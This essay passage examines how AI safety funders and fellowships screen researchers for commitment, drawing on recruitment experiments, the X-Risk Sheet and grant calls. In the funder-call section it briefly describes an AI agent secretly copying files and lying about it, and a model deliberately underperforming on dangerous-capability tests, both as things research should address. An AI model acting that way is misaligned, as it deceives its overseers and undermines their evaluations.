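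This gives some support to the MATS mentor who would rather select for curiosity than for concern about risk. It also suggests that wanting money doesn't necessarily make someone a less productive researcher. The salary result is less certain, because it roughly halved when Sauermann and Cohen compared people within the same company. This may be because some companies pay bonuses for patents and attract people who like bonuses. In *Fire in the Belly?*, a later study of more than 10,000 research employees, Sauermann found that people at start-ups cared less about salary than people at established firms but produced more patents. Their greater willingness to take risks explained part of the difference.

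Scientists who worked 59 hours a week had 87% more patent applications than those who worked 40, but differences in hours explained little of the links between motives and patents. Sauermann and Cohen suspected that motives affect which problems people choose and how they think about them, though they didn't measure either directly.

The timing leaves some doubt about cause and effect. The patent count covered about five years up to 2003, so many of the applications were filed before the 2001 survey of motives. A scientist may come to love intellectual challenge after succeeding at it. Sauermann and Cohen checked whether people with more patents had changed their motives more between the two surveys, and found no sign that they had.

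A bigger problem with applying the study to AI safety is that a patent count treats all inventions alike. Suppose two chemists are equally productive, but one chooses to work on malaria because she wants to help people and the other works on hair loss. They file the same number of patents, so the study would find that her wish to help made no difference. If concern about AI risk mostly affects what researchers work on, studies that count output will miss its effect.

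### Three recruitment drives

Surveys can't easily separate people's motives from everything else about them. Three experiments came closer by randomly assigning different places to see different advertisements for the same job. They tested whether money or career prospects drive away the people who care most, as the adverse selection argument predicts.

In Mexico, higher advertised pay attracted applicants who were more able and slightly more public-spirited. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a 2011 drive to hire 350 development agents for poor and often violent areas. Some of the 106 recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month and the rest 3,750. J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, reports in its summary, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, that applicants at the better-paid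 sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test, or about three IQ points on the usual scale, and 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service. The experiment didn't measure how well the people hired did the job.

In Uganda, advertising higher earnings discouraged committed people from applying. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, worked with the charity BRAC, which was recruiting women to visit households, give health advice and sell medicines and household goods. Workers' earnings varied widely, so recruitment leaflets could truthfully stress different figures. Some gave the maximum, 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), and others the minimum, 7,000 (about $2). J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the high figure attracted about three applicants per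 vacancy instead of two, but made women who had already volunteered in health care less likely to apply.

The women hired through the high-pay leaflets also did fewer checks on mothers before and after birth, and after two years they were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. This looks like the result of hiring less committed people, though disappointment may also have contributed. Someone who expects 200,000 shillings and earns much less has a good reason to leave, however much she cares about her neighbours' health.

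The Zambian experiment is the most informative, because it measured motives at the start and health at the end. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues worked with the government as it recruited community health assistants in 48 districts (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). Recruitment posters in half the districts advertised the chance to "gain skills and boost your career", while those in the other half read "Want to serve your community?" Once hired, everyone trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied.

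The career posters attracted people with better exam results. On average, these applicants also seemed a little less inclined to help others, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Local panels then hired mostly from the best qualified. The people they hired in the career districts were more able than those hired in the other districts, and just as inclined to help others.

They also did better work. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

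### Why able applicants may also be committed

Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by what applicants could have earned elsewhere. Able people usually have better alternatives, so an able person who still wants a modest public service job probably cares about the work. In an invented example, each applicant values the work itself at between 0 and 10, depending on their commitment, and takes the job if that value plus the job's career value is more than their other offer.

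| Value of the applicant's other offer | Who applies if the job's career value is 10 | Who applies if it is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (modest ability) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 16 (high ability) | Only those with commitment above 6 | Those with commitment above 2 |
| 20 (very high ability) | Nobody | Only those with commitment above 6 |

Raising the career value from 10 to 14 attracts some able people who care little about the work, as critics of careerism fear. An employer who hired at random would get more of them. But an employer who hired only the ablest applicants would now get people with very high ability instead of high ability, and their commitment would still be above 6.

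This argument fits some safety jobs much better than others. A non-profit that hires on skill may get commitment too, because strong machine learning researchers could earn far more elsewhere. Taking a safety job at a leading company, which pays its other teams the same, is much weaker evidence of commitment. MATS is harder to classify, because its $19,200 stipend and free housing are little compared with a company salary, but a careerist would join for the job that comes afterwards.

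### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what applicants inferred about the job from its pay. In Uganda the work combined helping people with selling them things, and many applicants had little other information about it. Those who saw the highest figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to think that making money came before improving health. The Mexican job was a government post with an ordinary salary, and the higher offer was only a third above the lower one, whereas in Uganda the high figure was almost 30 times the low one.

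Competition mattered too, at least in Zambia. There were about seven applicants for each post, so panels could pass over the weaker ones, who were also less prosocial. In Uganda, with only two or three applicants per vacancy, panels had much less choice. But competition can't explain the Mexican result, because applicants offered higher pay there were no less motivated before anyone was hired.

The difference may also be partly due to how researchers measured commitment. The Mexican applicants answered questions about compassion and civic duty in an exam for a job they wanted. A higher salary gives people more reason to exaggerate, so some of the extra public spirit they reported may not have been real. Deserranno was able to look at whether women had volunteered before, which is harder to fake. Nobody has run the three experiments in one country with the same measures, so it's impossible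 to say how much each explanation contributes.

A later experiment with agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone is of little help here. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, reports that financial incentives and community monitoring made a difference, but has "no good news" on recruitment.

The Ugandan result suggests that, in AI safety, a program's message may matter as much as its pay. A fellowship that pays well but is advertised mainly as a way to reduce risk may not put off applicants who are worried about that risk. Advertising how many fellows end up at famous companies might put them off, because it indicates what sort of people they would be working with.

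### What nobody can count

The Zambian result depends on a measure of outcomes, which AI safety lacks. Ashraf and colleagues could count household visits and then weigh the children to see whether the visits had helped. In AI safety, one can count papers, citations and jobs, which are roughly equivalent to the visits, but nobody can measure how much a paper has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

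The Zambian workers also had assigned tasks. A health assistant who wanted a promotion had to visit the same households as a devoted one, so pursuing her ambition also served the villagers. A safety researcher often has to decide what to study, and the project that will impress the next employer may do little to reduce risk.

Suppose a careerist writes ten papers in the time it takes a worried researcher to write six. If two of the careerist's papers and four of the worried researcher's reduce risk, the worried researcher has done twice as much good, but counting papers would make the careerist look 67% more productive. With other numbers the careerist could easily do more good, and no existing data show which numbers are realistic.

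Talent can also do harm in AI research, as it rarely does in a village clinic. A gifted researcher with no interest in risk may find and publish a way to make models more capable. So the Zambian experiment is good evidence that career prospects needn't ruin a public service, but weaker evidence that an AI safety programme can hire for talent without screening for motives. The programme would need mentors or managers who could direct talented people to the right problems.

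### How motives change after entry

Knowing exactly why people entered would be of limited use if their reasons soon changed. Established scientists' reasons seem fairly stable. Sauermann and Cohen found that 77% of participants gave intellectual challenge the same importance in 2003 as in 2001, and 66% did for independence. But most had given challenge the top score at the start, so it had little room to rise, and the typical participant had finished their PhD about nine years earlier. A 23-year-old on a first fellowship may be much easier to influence.

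The Zambian health workers' views did change. When they arrived for training, Ashraf and colleagues gave each of them 50 beans to divide among cards describing the job's benefits, so putting more on one card left fewer for the others. Workers who had answered the career posters put 38% more weight on career opportunities than those who had answered the community posters.

When the researchers repeated the exercise 22 months later, the difference in how the two groups described the job had disappeared. The people recruited through the community posters now put 27% more weight on career opportunities than before and 15% less on serving the community. They had learned during training that the job offered promotion, so this isn't quite a change of motive. The people from the career districts still did better work, which suggests that their advantage probably came more from their abilities and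 ambition than from what they thought the job was for.

By 2019, only five of the original 307 health workers had applied to train for a more senior profession, and three had got a place, even though an entry-level nurse earned almost twice as much as a health assistant. Staff recruited through the career posters were no more likely to leave than the others. However, moving up meant going back to school, whereas a safety researcher at an AI company can sometimes move to a capabilities team within the same company.

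Nobody seems to have tracked AI safety researchers' motives in this way, and the MATS records are a poor substitute. Reviewers rate applicants' safety motivation from what they write, and months later mentors rate their mission alignment after working with them. A fellow who gets a low rating from the reviewer and a high one from the mentor may have started to worry about AI during the programme, or may have been worried all along and written a bad application.

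## How funders and employers try to tell cases apart

Funders and employers have to choose people and projects before anyone knows how useful the research will be. Some examine the proposed project, some look for commitment in the applicant, and some offer low pay, hoping to put off people who only want a good job. It is hard to tell whether these methods work, because funders and employers rarely report what happened to the people and projects they turned down.

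### Fifteen questions about a project

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a form, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in when they claim that a paper reduces existential risk. Seven of the form's 15 items need a written answer, and the other eight are checkboxes.

| Item | What researchers write or tick | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write how the work should reduce existential risk | Sets out the theory of change |
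| 2 | Write which dangers it reduces directly | Ties the work to particular failures |
| 3 | Write which contributing factors it improves indirectly | Allows for work on safety culture, standards or costs |
| 4 | Write a scenario in which it prevents sudden, large-scale deaths, or does great good in another way | Separates preventing catastrophe from other benefits |
| 5 | Tick if the results rest on strong assumptions, lack tests on leading models or tasks, or depend on fine settings | Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build AI |
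| 6 | Tick if no practical system could plausibly far outperform people at the task | Tests whether future AI could make the work obsolete |
| 7 | Tick if the method relies heavily on experts, hand-built features or human reliability | People are unreliable |
| 8 | Tick if the method costs a lot of capability or profit | Competing companies would drop it unless the law required it |
| 9 | Write why it improves safety more than general capabilities | Makes the case for differential safety progress |
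| 10 | Write how it might speed up capabilities or existential risks | Makes researchers argue against themselves |
| 11 | Tick if it advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | Reveals side effects on capabilities |
| 12 | Tick if it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, helpfulness or using the internet | Reveals side effects on capabilities |
| 13 | Tick if intelligence or education strongly predicts the same skill in people | Gives a rough sign that the skill tracks general ability |
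| 14 | Tick if the safety gain comes with, or from, other gains in capability | Suggests that the side effects are large |
| 15 | Write any remaining doubts | Ties up loose ends |

Ticks generally count against a project, but Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive. A method gets a tick at item 8 if it makes models much less capable, and at some of items 11 to 14 if it makes them more capable. The ideal project therefore improves safety without changing general ability much.

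The Anthropic fellows would probably have ticked items 11, 12 and 14 for their paper on training a model without human answers. They could still have argued under items 1 and 9 that the method would help people supervise systems too advanced to check. Joseph could then have attacked their own written argument instead of two he had heard from others.

Item 3 is the loosest. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is simplistic to require every project to directly prevent a particular disaster, because accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes. A project that makes a safety feature cheaper may do as much good as one that fixes a fault. This is sensible engineering, but it lets almost anyone claim an indirect benefit.

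Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves a safety score and how much it improves general ability, but researchers can complete the accompanying form without giving any numbers. Ren and colleagues later made a similar comparison for whole tests.

### Box-ticking or a claim to attack

In a reply to Scholl's post on safety-washing, one reader said the form reminded them of the safety questionnaires they had filled in before running studies as a psychology student. They recalled that most students kept to their original plans and adjusted their answers just before the deadline, while the very conscientious ones used the questionnaires to show how diligently they could fill in a form.

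The reader's example was a new paper on using AI to forecast world events. The argument in its sheet was that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence that AI might cause. The reader had spent about two years building a forecasting platform but stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. The reader thought that, with arguments this abstract, one could find some way in which most AI papers help. The reader also expected that if the sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, which would increase safety-washing.

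Someone who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit the sheets, but thought they could exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness more easily. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could have told each funder a different story, and the critic who found their argument unconvincing would have had nothing in writing to judge. A sheet would force researchers whose papers are mostly about capabilities to admit it or make a contorted argument that others could refute. The defender would have worried a little about requiring sheets at every conference, and preferred to require them only for papers that claim to be about safety or whose authors want safety funding.

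The critic had found the weak claim in a sheet and attacked it from experience, which is what the defender hoped readers would do. But few reviewers have spent two years on the subject of the paper they are reviewing. The critic is right if funders only check that applicants have filled in the boxes.

A workshop at a leading machine learning conference offered $50,000, half its prize fund, to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, according to its announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022). Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about the risk, which would have made it harder to win with a token paragraph. Still, the prize also gave researchers a financial incentive to claim that their work was relevant to existential risk.

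Researchers were still filling in the sheets in 2024. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the collection of harmful requests, concedes at item 10 that tools for finding a model's weaknesses could make AI more reliable, giving companies a stronger reason to let it act on its own. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the weapons knowledge test, says that making a model forget dangerous knowledge does not improve its general capabilities, but admits that doing so might remove knowledge useful for defence. These claims are specific enough for a critic to dispute. But Hendrycks was an author of both papers, and there is little sign that the practice spread far beyond his circle or lasted beyond 2024. The sheets therefore show how the form's inventors use it, but are very little evidence of how a careerist would fill it in.

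Even Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, has supported work that would do badly on the sheet. It has given outside researchers free computing power for safety research, and the resulting papers listed in its *CAIS Compute Cluster* include WebArena, whose title describes a realistic web environment for building autonomous agents. The general goals that earn a tick under item 12 include sequential decision making and internet access. Supporting WebArena may have been reasonable, since people can also use such an environment to look for dangerous behaviour, but a critic could understandably call it capabilities research.

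### What funders put in writing

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants first submitted a 300-word summary. If it was promising, they sent research plans and a budget, and for a small grant a short video call would probably complete the process. The funder encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, because it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce impactful work. That is a funder's impression of its own grants, but it explains why the request put so little weight on past commitment.

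The funder's two main worries were that AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflict with those of their users, and that current safety methods might fail on systems far more capable than people. Applicants might have to explain how their proposal addressed one of these worries.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) covers 21 research areas in technical AI safety, with detailed conditions that depend on the topic. For research on misbehaving models, Open Philanthropy wanted "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developers tried to forbid. If an AI agent tidying a company's files secretly copies them and then lies about it, that is a competent violation, whereas deleting the wrong folder because it misread the instructions is a mistake. Open Philanthropy expected developers to fix such mistakes anyway as they made models more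 capable, so it didn't want to pay for research on them. It therefore required differential safety progress, as the NSF had also tried to do, but relied on an argument about which failures would disappear rather than a measured correlation with capabilities.

Open Philanthropy did accept some dual-use work. One of its favourite areas was using knowledge of a model's internal workings for practical purposes, including drawing out the model's full abilities during safety tests. Evaluators need this because a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that strong versions of these methods could also make models more capable, for example by removing "noise" from their internal settings.

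Applicants in that area had to compare their method with the best alternatives that don't look inside the model. This is a useful test for relabelled work. If an interpretability method makes a model more truthful, the result means much less if a carefully worded instruction works equally well.

A funder's knowledge also limits what it can screen. In its call, Open Philanthropy admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for conceptual research on risks and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which are among the hardest proposals to judge. This gave sincere applicants a reason to choose more familiar projects, consistent with the MATS mentor's complaint about legible research.

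Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals excludes work that isn't likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks from AI, which avoids some arguments about the word "safety". The invented study of a hiring model would almost certainly be excluded, whatever its author called it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a separate fund, the Alignment Project, with other backers. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project must either help stop AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to, or help design systems that don't try. These conditions concern the purpose of the research and not its side effects, so a training method that made models better behaved and also much more capable could be within the fund's scope, although reviewers might still object to it.

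The timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gave shortlisted applicants in the first round four weeks to develop a full proposal with a "Research Sponsor". An independent panel then reviewed the proposals, and each backer scored them by its own criteria, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. The sponsor should learn more about an applicant from four weeks of working together than from a form. But the sponsor also helps improve the proposal, so a convincing theory of change in the final version may be partly the sponsor's work.

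Griffin (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications competed for the 60 grants. As with MATS, the low acceptance rate (about 7.5%) doesn't show that the panel chose well.

UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund has the most direct written test for relabelling. For grants of £50,000 to £200,000, AISI asks for "clear pathways to impact" and for research that would not happen without the money. Someone who only wants to rename an existing project would often have continued it without the grant. But every applicant has a reason to say that the project depends on the grant. To check, AISI would have to find out what rejected applicants did next. In the Swedish study, rejected applicants changed direction about as much as the winners.

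### Relying on other people's judgement

A funder that can't judge every subject itself can ask people who know the field. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR AI, which distributes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applicants. This should keep out most people who have merely learned the right vocabulary, but it also excludes committed newcomers whom no expert has met.

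MATS uses a longer chain of selection, in which staff choose advisors, the advisors help choose mentors, and the mentors choose fellows, who often pick their own projects. For the winter 2024–25 round, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take only 80. It listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and got the 12 who were available. They came from safety non-profits, policy think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of AI companies.

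Each advisor mainly rated applicants in their own area, and the typical applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of at least 7 out of 10. It also took some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it thought its advisors might share biases. Relatively few interpretability researchers got in, while people working on evaluations or on oversight and control made up a larger share of those accepted than of those who applied. The panel may have seen through some fashionable proposals, or it may have preferred other topics.

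A commenter on LessWrong objected that outsiders couldn't judge the panel from this description, because having once worked at a big AI company is little evidence of an advisor's judgement. The commenter wanted MATS to publish the advisors' names, which would also make somebody accountable for the choices. MATS had explained that it couldn't share details such as what an advisor had said about a particular applicant. That is a good reason to keep the ratings private, but a weaker one for withholding the names.

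The panel also resembles Habryka's example of the car dealer who owns the inspection business, because some advisors came from the kinds of organisation that fund safety research or hire MATS fellows. They may know better than anyone what good safety work looks like, but they are unlikely to correct a mistake the whole field is making. MATS gave no evidence that mentors rated 8 produce better research than mentors rated 6.

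### Looking for commitment in a person

Employers often say that they want both skill and commitment. Anthropic's announcement of its pilot fellowship said the company was just as interested in newcomers who could demonstrate exceptional technical ability and "a genuine commitment to / interest in" safe and beneficial AI. This wording accepts either commitment or interest, and interest is much easier to show. A strong engineer who finds the technical problems fascinating could qualify without ever having worried about a catastrophe. The pilot was mainly for mid-career professionals moving into safety, so requiring years of previous safety work would have excluded the people it was looking for.

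Coefficient Giving looks for slightly different things in the people who will do the screening. Its technical safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, takes MATS fellows as junior grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* has a short list of qualities, including good judgement, critical thinking and clear communication, along with relevant papers, earlier safety training programmes and jobs at safety organisations. Concern about risk isn't on the list, though a candidate with that background would usually have had to show some. Past programmes are an unreliable qualification because an ambitious person can collect them. In the analysis of MATS applications, a simple count of past safety activities had almost no predictive value.

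The usual hiring methods are weak tests of commitment. An interviewer who asks why someone cares about AI risk may learn mostly how well the applicant has prepared. A reference from a supervisor is better, because the supervisor has seen which problems the person chose when nobody was testing them, but supervisors also want their students to get jobs. Most work tests measure skill, though an employer could design one to test commitment, for example by giving applicants a result that makes a model both safer and more capable and asking what they would publish. Applicants could still give the answer they think the employer wants.

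Past unpaid work is harder to fake because the applicant has already spent time on it. Someone who spent a year of weekends testing models for deception, before the field had any good jobs, probably cared about the subject. Unpaid work may be weak evidence now that a few months of volunteering can lead to a well-paid job.

### When a sacrifice is informative

Unpaid work is an example of a costly signal. For such a signal to separate two kinds of applicant, its cost has to exceed the gain for uncommitted people but not for committed ones. If *c* and *g* are the cost and the gain for a committed applicant, and *c*′ and *g*′ are the same for an uncommitted one, the signal works when

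*c* < *g* and *c*′ > *g*′.

An X-Risk Sheet takes an afternoon to complete whether or not the applicant cares about the risk, so it can only help people judge the project, not the applicant.

Low pay can screen out researchers who aren't committed to safety work. Suppose two researchers could each earn $150,000 a year elsewhere, and a safety non-profit offers them $110,000. Both think the job would improve their later careers by an amount worth $20,000 a year. The committed researcher also values the work itself at $50,000 a year, while the other doesn't value it at all. The committed researcher accepts because the total benefit of $70,000 exceeds the $40,000 pay cut, while the other declines because the $20,000 career benefit doesn't cover it.

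The same pay cut stops working if the job becomes prestigious. Once the career benefit is worth $45,000 a year, the uncommitted researcher accepts too, and the non-profit would have to cut its salary below $105,000 to keep that person out. A leading AI company can't use this method if its safety staff earn the same as their colleagues, as Kidd says they do.

Low pay also excludes committed people who can't afford it, and it may not deter careerists who have money. A third hypothetical researcher cares as much as the first but has debts and supports two parents, so each lost dollar hurts twice as much. The pay cut feels like a loss of $80,000, which is more than the $70,000 gain, and the researcher turns the job down. A fourth has no interest in safety but has rich parents, so each lost dollar hurts only a quarter as much. The cut feels like a loss of $10,000, which is less than the original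 career benefit of $20,000, and this researcher takes the job.

Unpaid internships and long gaps between grants have the same fault. An employer could offer extra money to people in need, but it would have to check who needs it, because otherwise uncommitted applicants could also ask for the supplement and the low salary would no longer put them off.

A bigger sacrifice would be more convincing, but employers can't ask applicants to risk $2 million, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI. Most junior researchers don't have that much money to lose.

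### A screen, and what coaching does to it

Even a fairly good screen lets through many uncommitted applicants when they greatly outnumber committed ones. Suppose the invented fellowship, now prestigious, has 150 committed applicants and 850 uncommitted ones, and its interviewers pass 80% of the committed applicants and 30% of the rest. Then 120 committed and 255 uncommitted applicants get through. The committed share rises from 15% to 32%, but about two-thirds of those who pass are still uncommitted, and the interviewers have rejected 30 committed applicants.

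If the fellowship fills its 120 places at random from those who passed, it will get about 38 committed fellows instead of 18. For half of those who pass to be committed, the interviewers would have to pass only about 14% of the uncommitted applicants while still passing 80% of the committed ones.

These pass rates are probably optimistic. The hypothetical interview would have an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.646 for MATS's risk-ranking score, which predicted whom mentors wanted rather than who was committed.

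Now suppose former applicants describe the interview online, and someone writes a guide to the expected answers. Uncommitted applicants learn to discuss deceptive AI with feeling. Committed applicants do no better than before, because they were already giving those answers.

| Uncommitted applicants who pass | Number who pass, committed and uncommitted | Committed share | Committed fellows among 120 |
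|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no coaching) | 120 and 255 | 32% | 38 |
| 50% | 120 and 425 | 22% | 26 |
| 60% | 120 and 510 | 19% | 23 |
| 80% | 120 and 680 | 15% | 18 |

In the last row, the fellowship's interview works no better than picking applicants at random, although it still rejects 200 people and looks just as demanding to someone who sees only the totals.

A second test could make up for some of this. If a work trial also passed 80% of the committed and 30% of the uncommitted, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first test, 96 committed people and about 77 uncommitted people would pass both. The committed share would rise to 56%, but 54 of the original 150 committed people would have been rejected. In practice, errors in tests of commitment are often related, since a person who charmed the interviewer may have charmed the referee too.

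Keeping selection criteria secret would slow the coaching, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the selectors have good judgement, which was the complaint about MATS's advisors. This dilemma is less severe when funders test the project rather than the applicant. Applicants who read that a funder values commitment can learn to sound committed without changing anything else. But if the funder asks for interpretability methods to be compared with a simple written instruction, they have to run the comparison, and the funder gets the result whatever their motives were.
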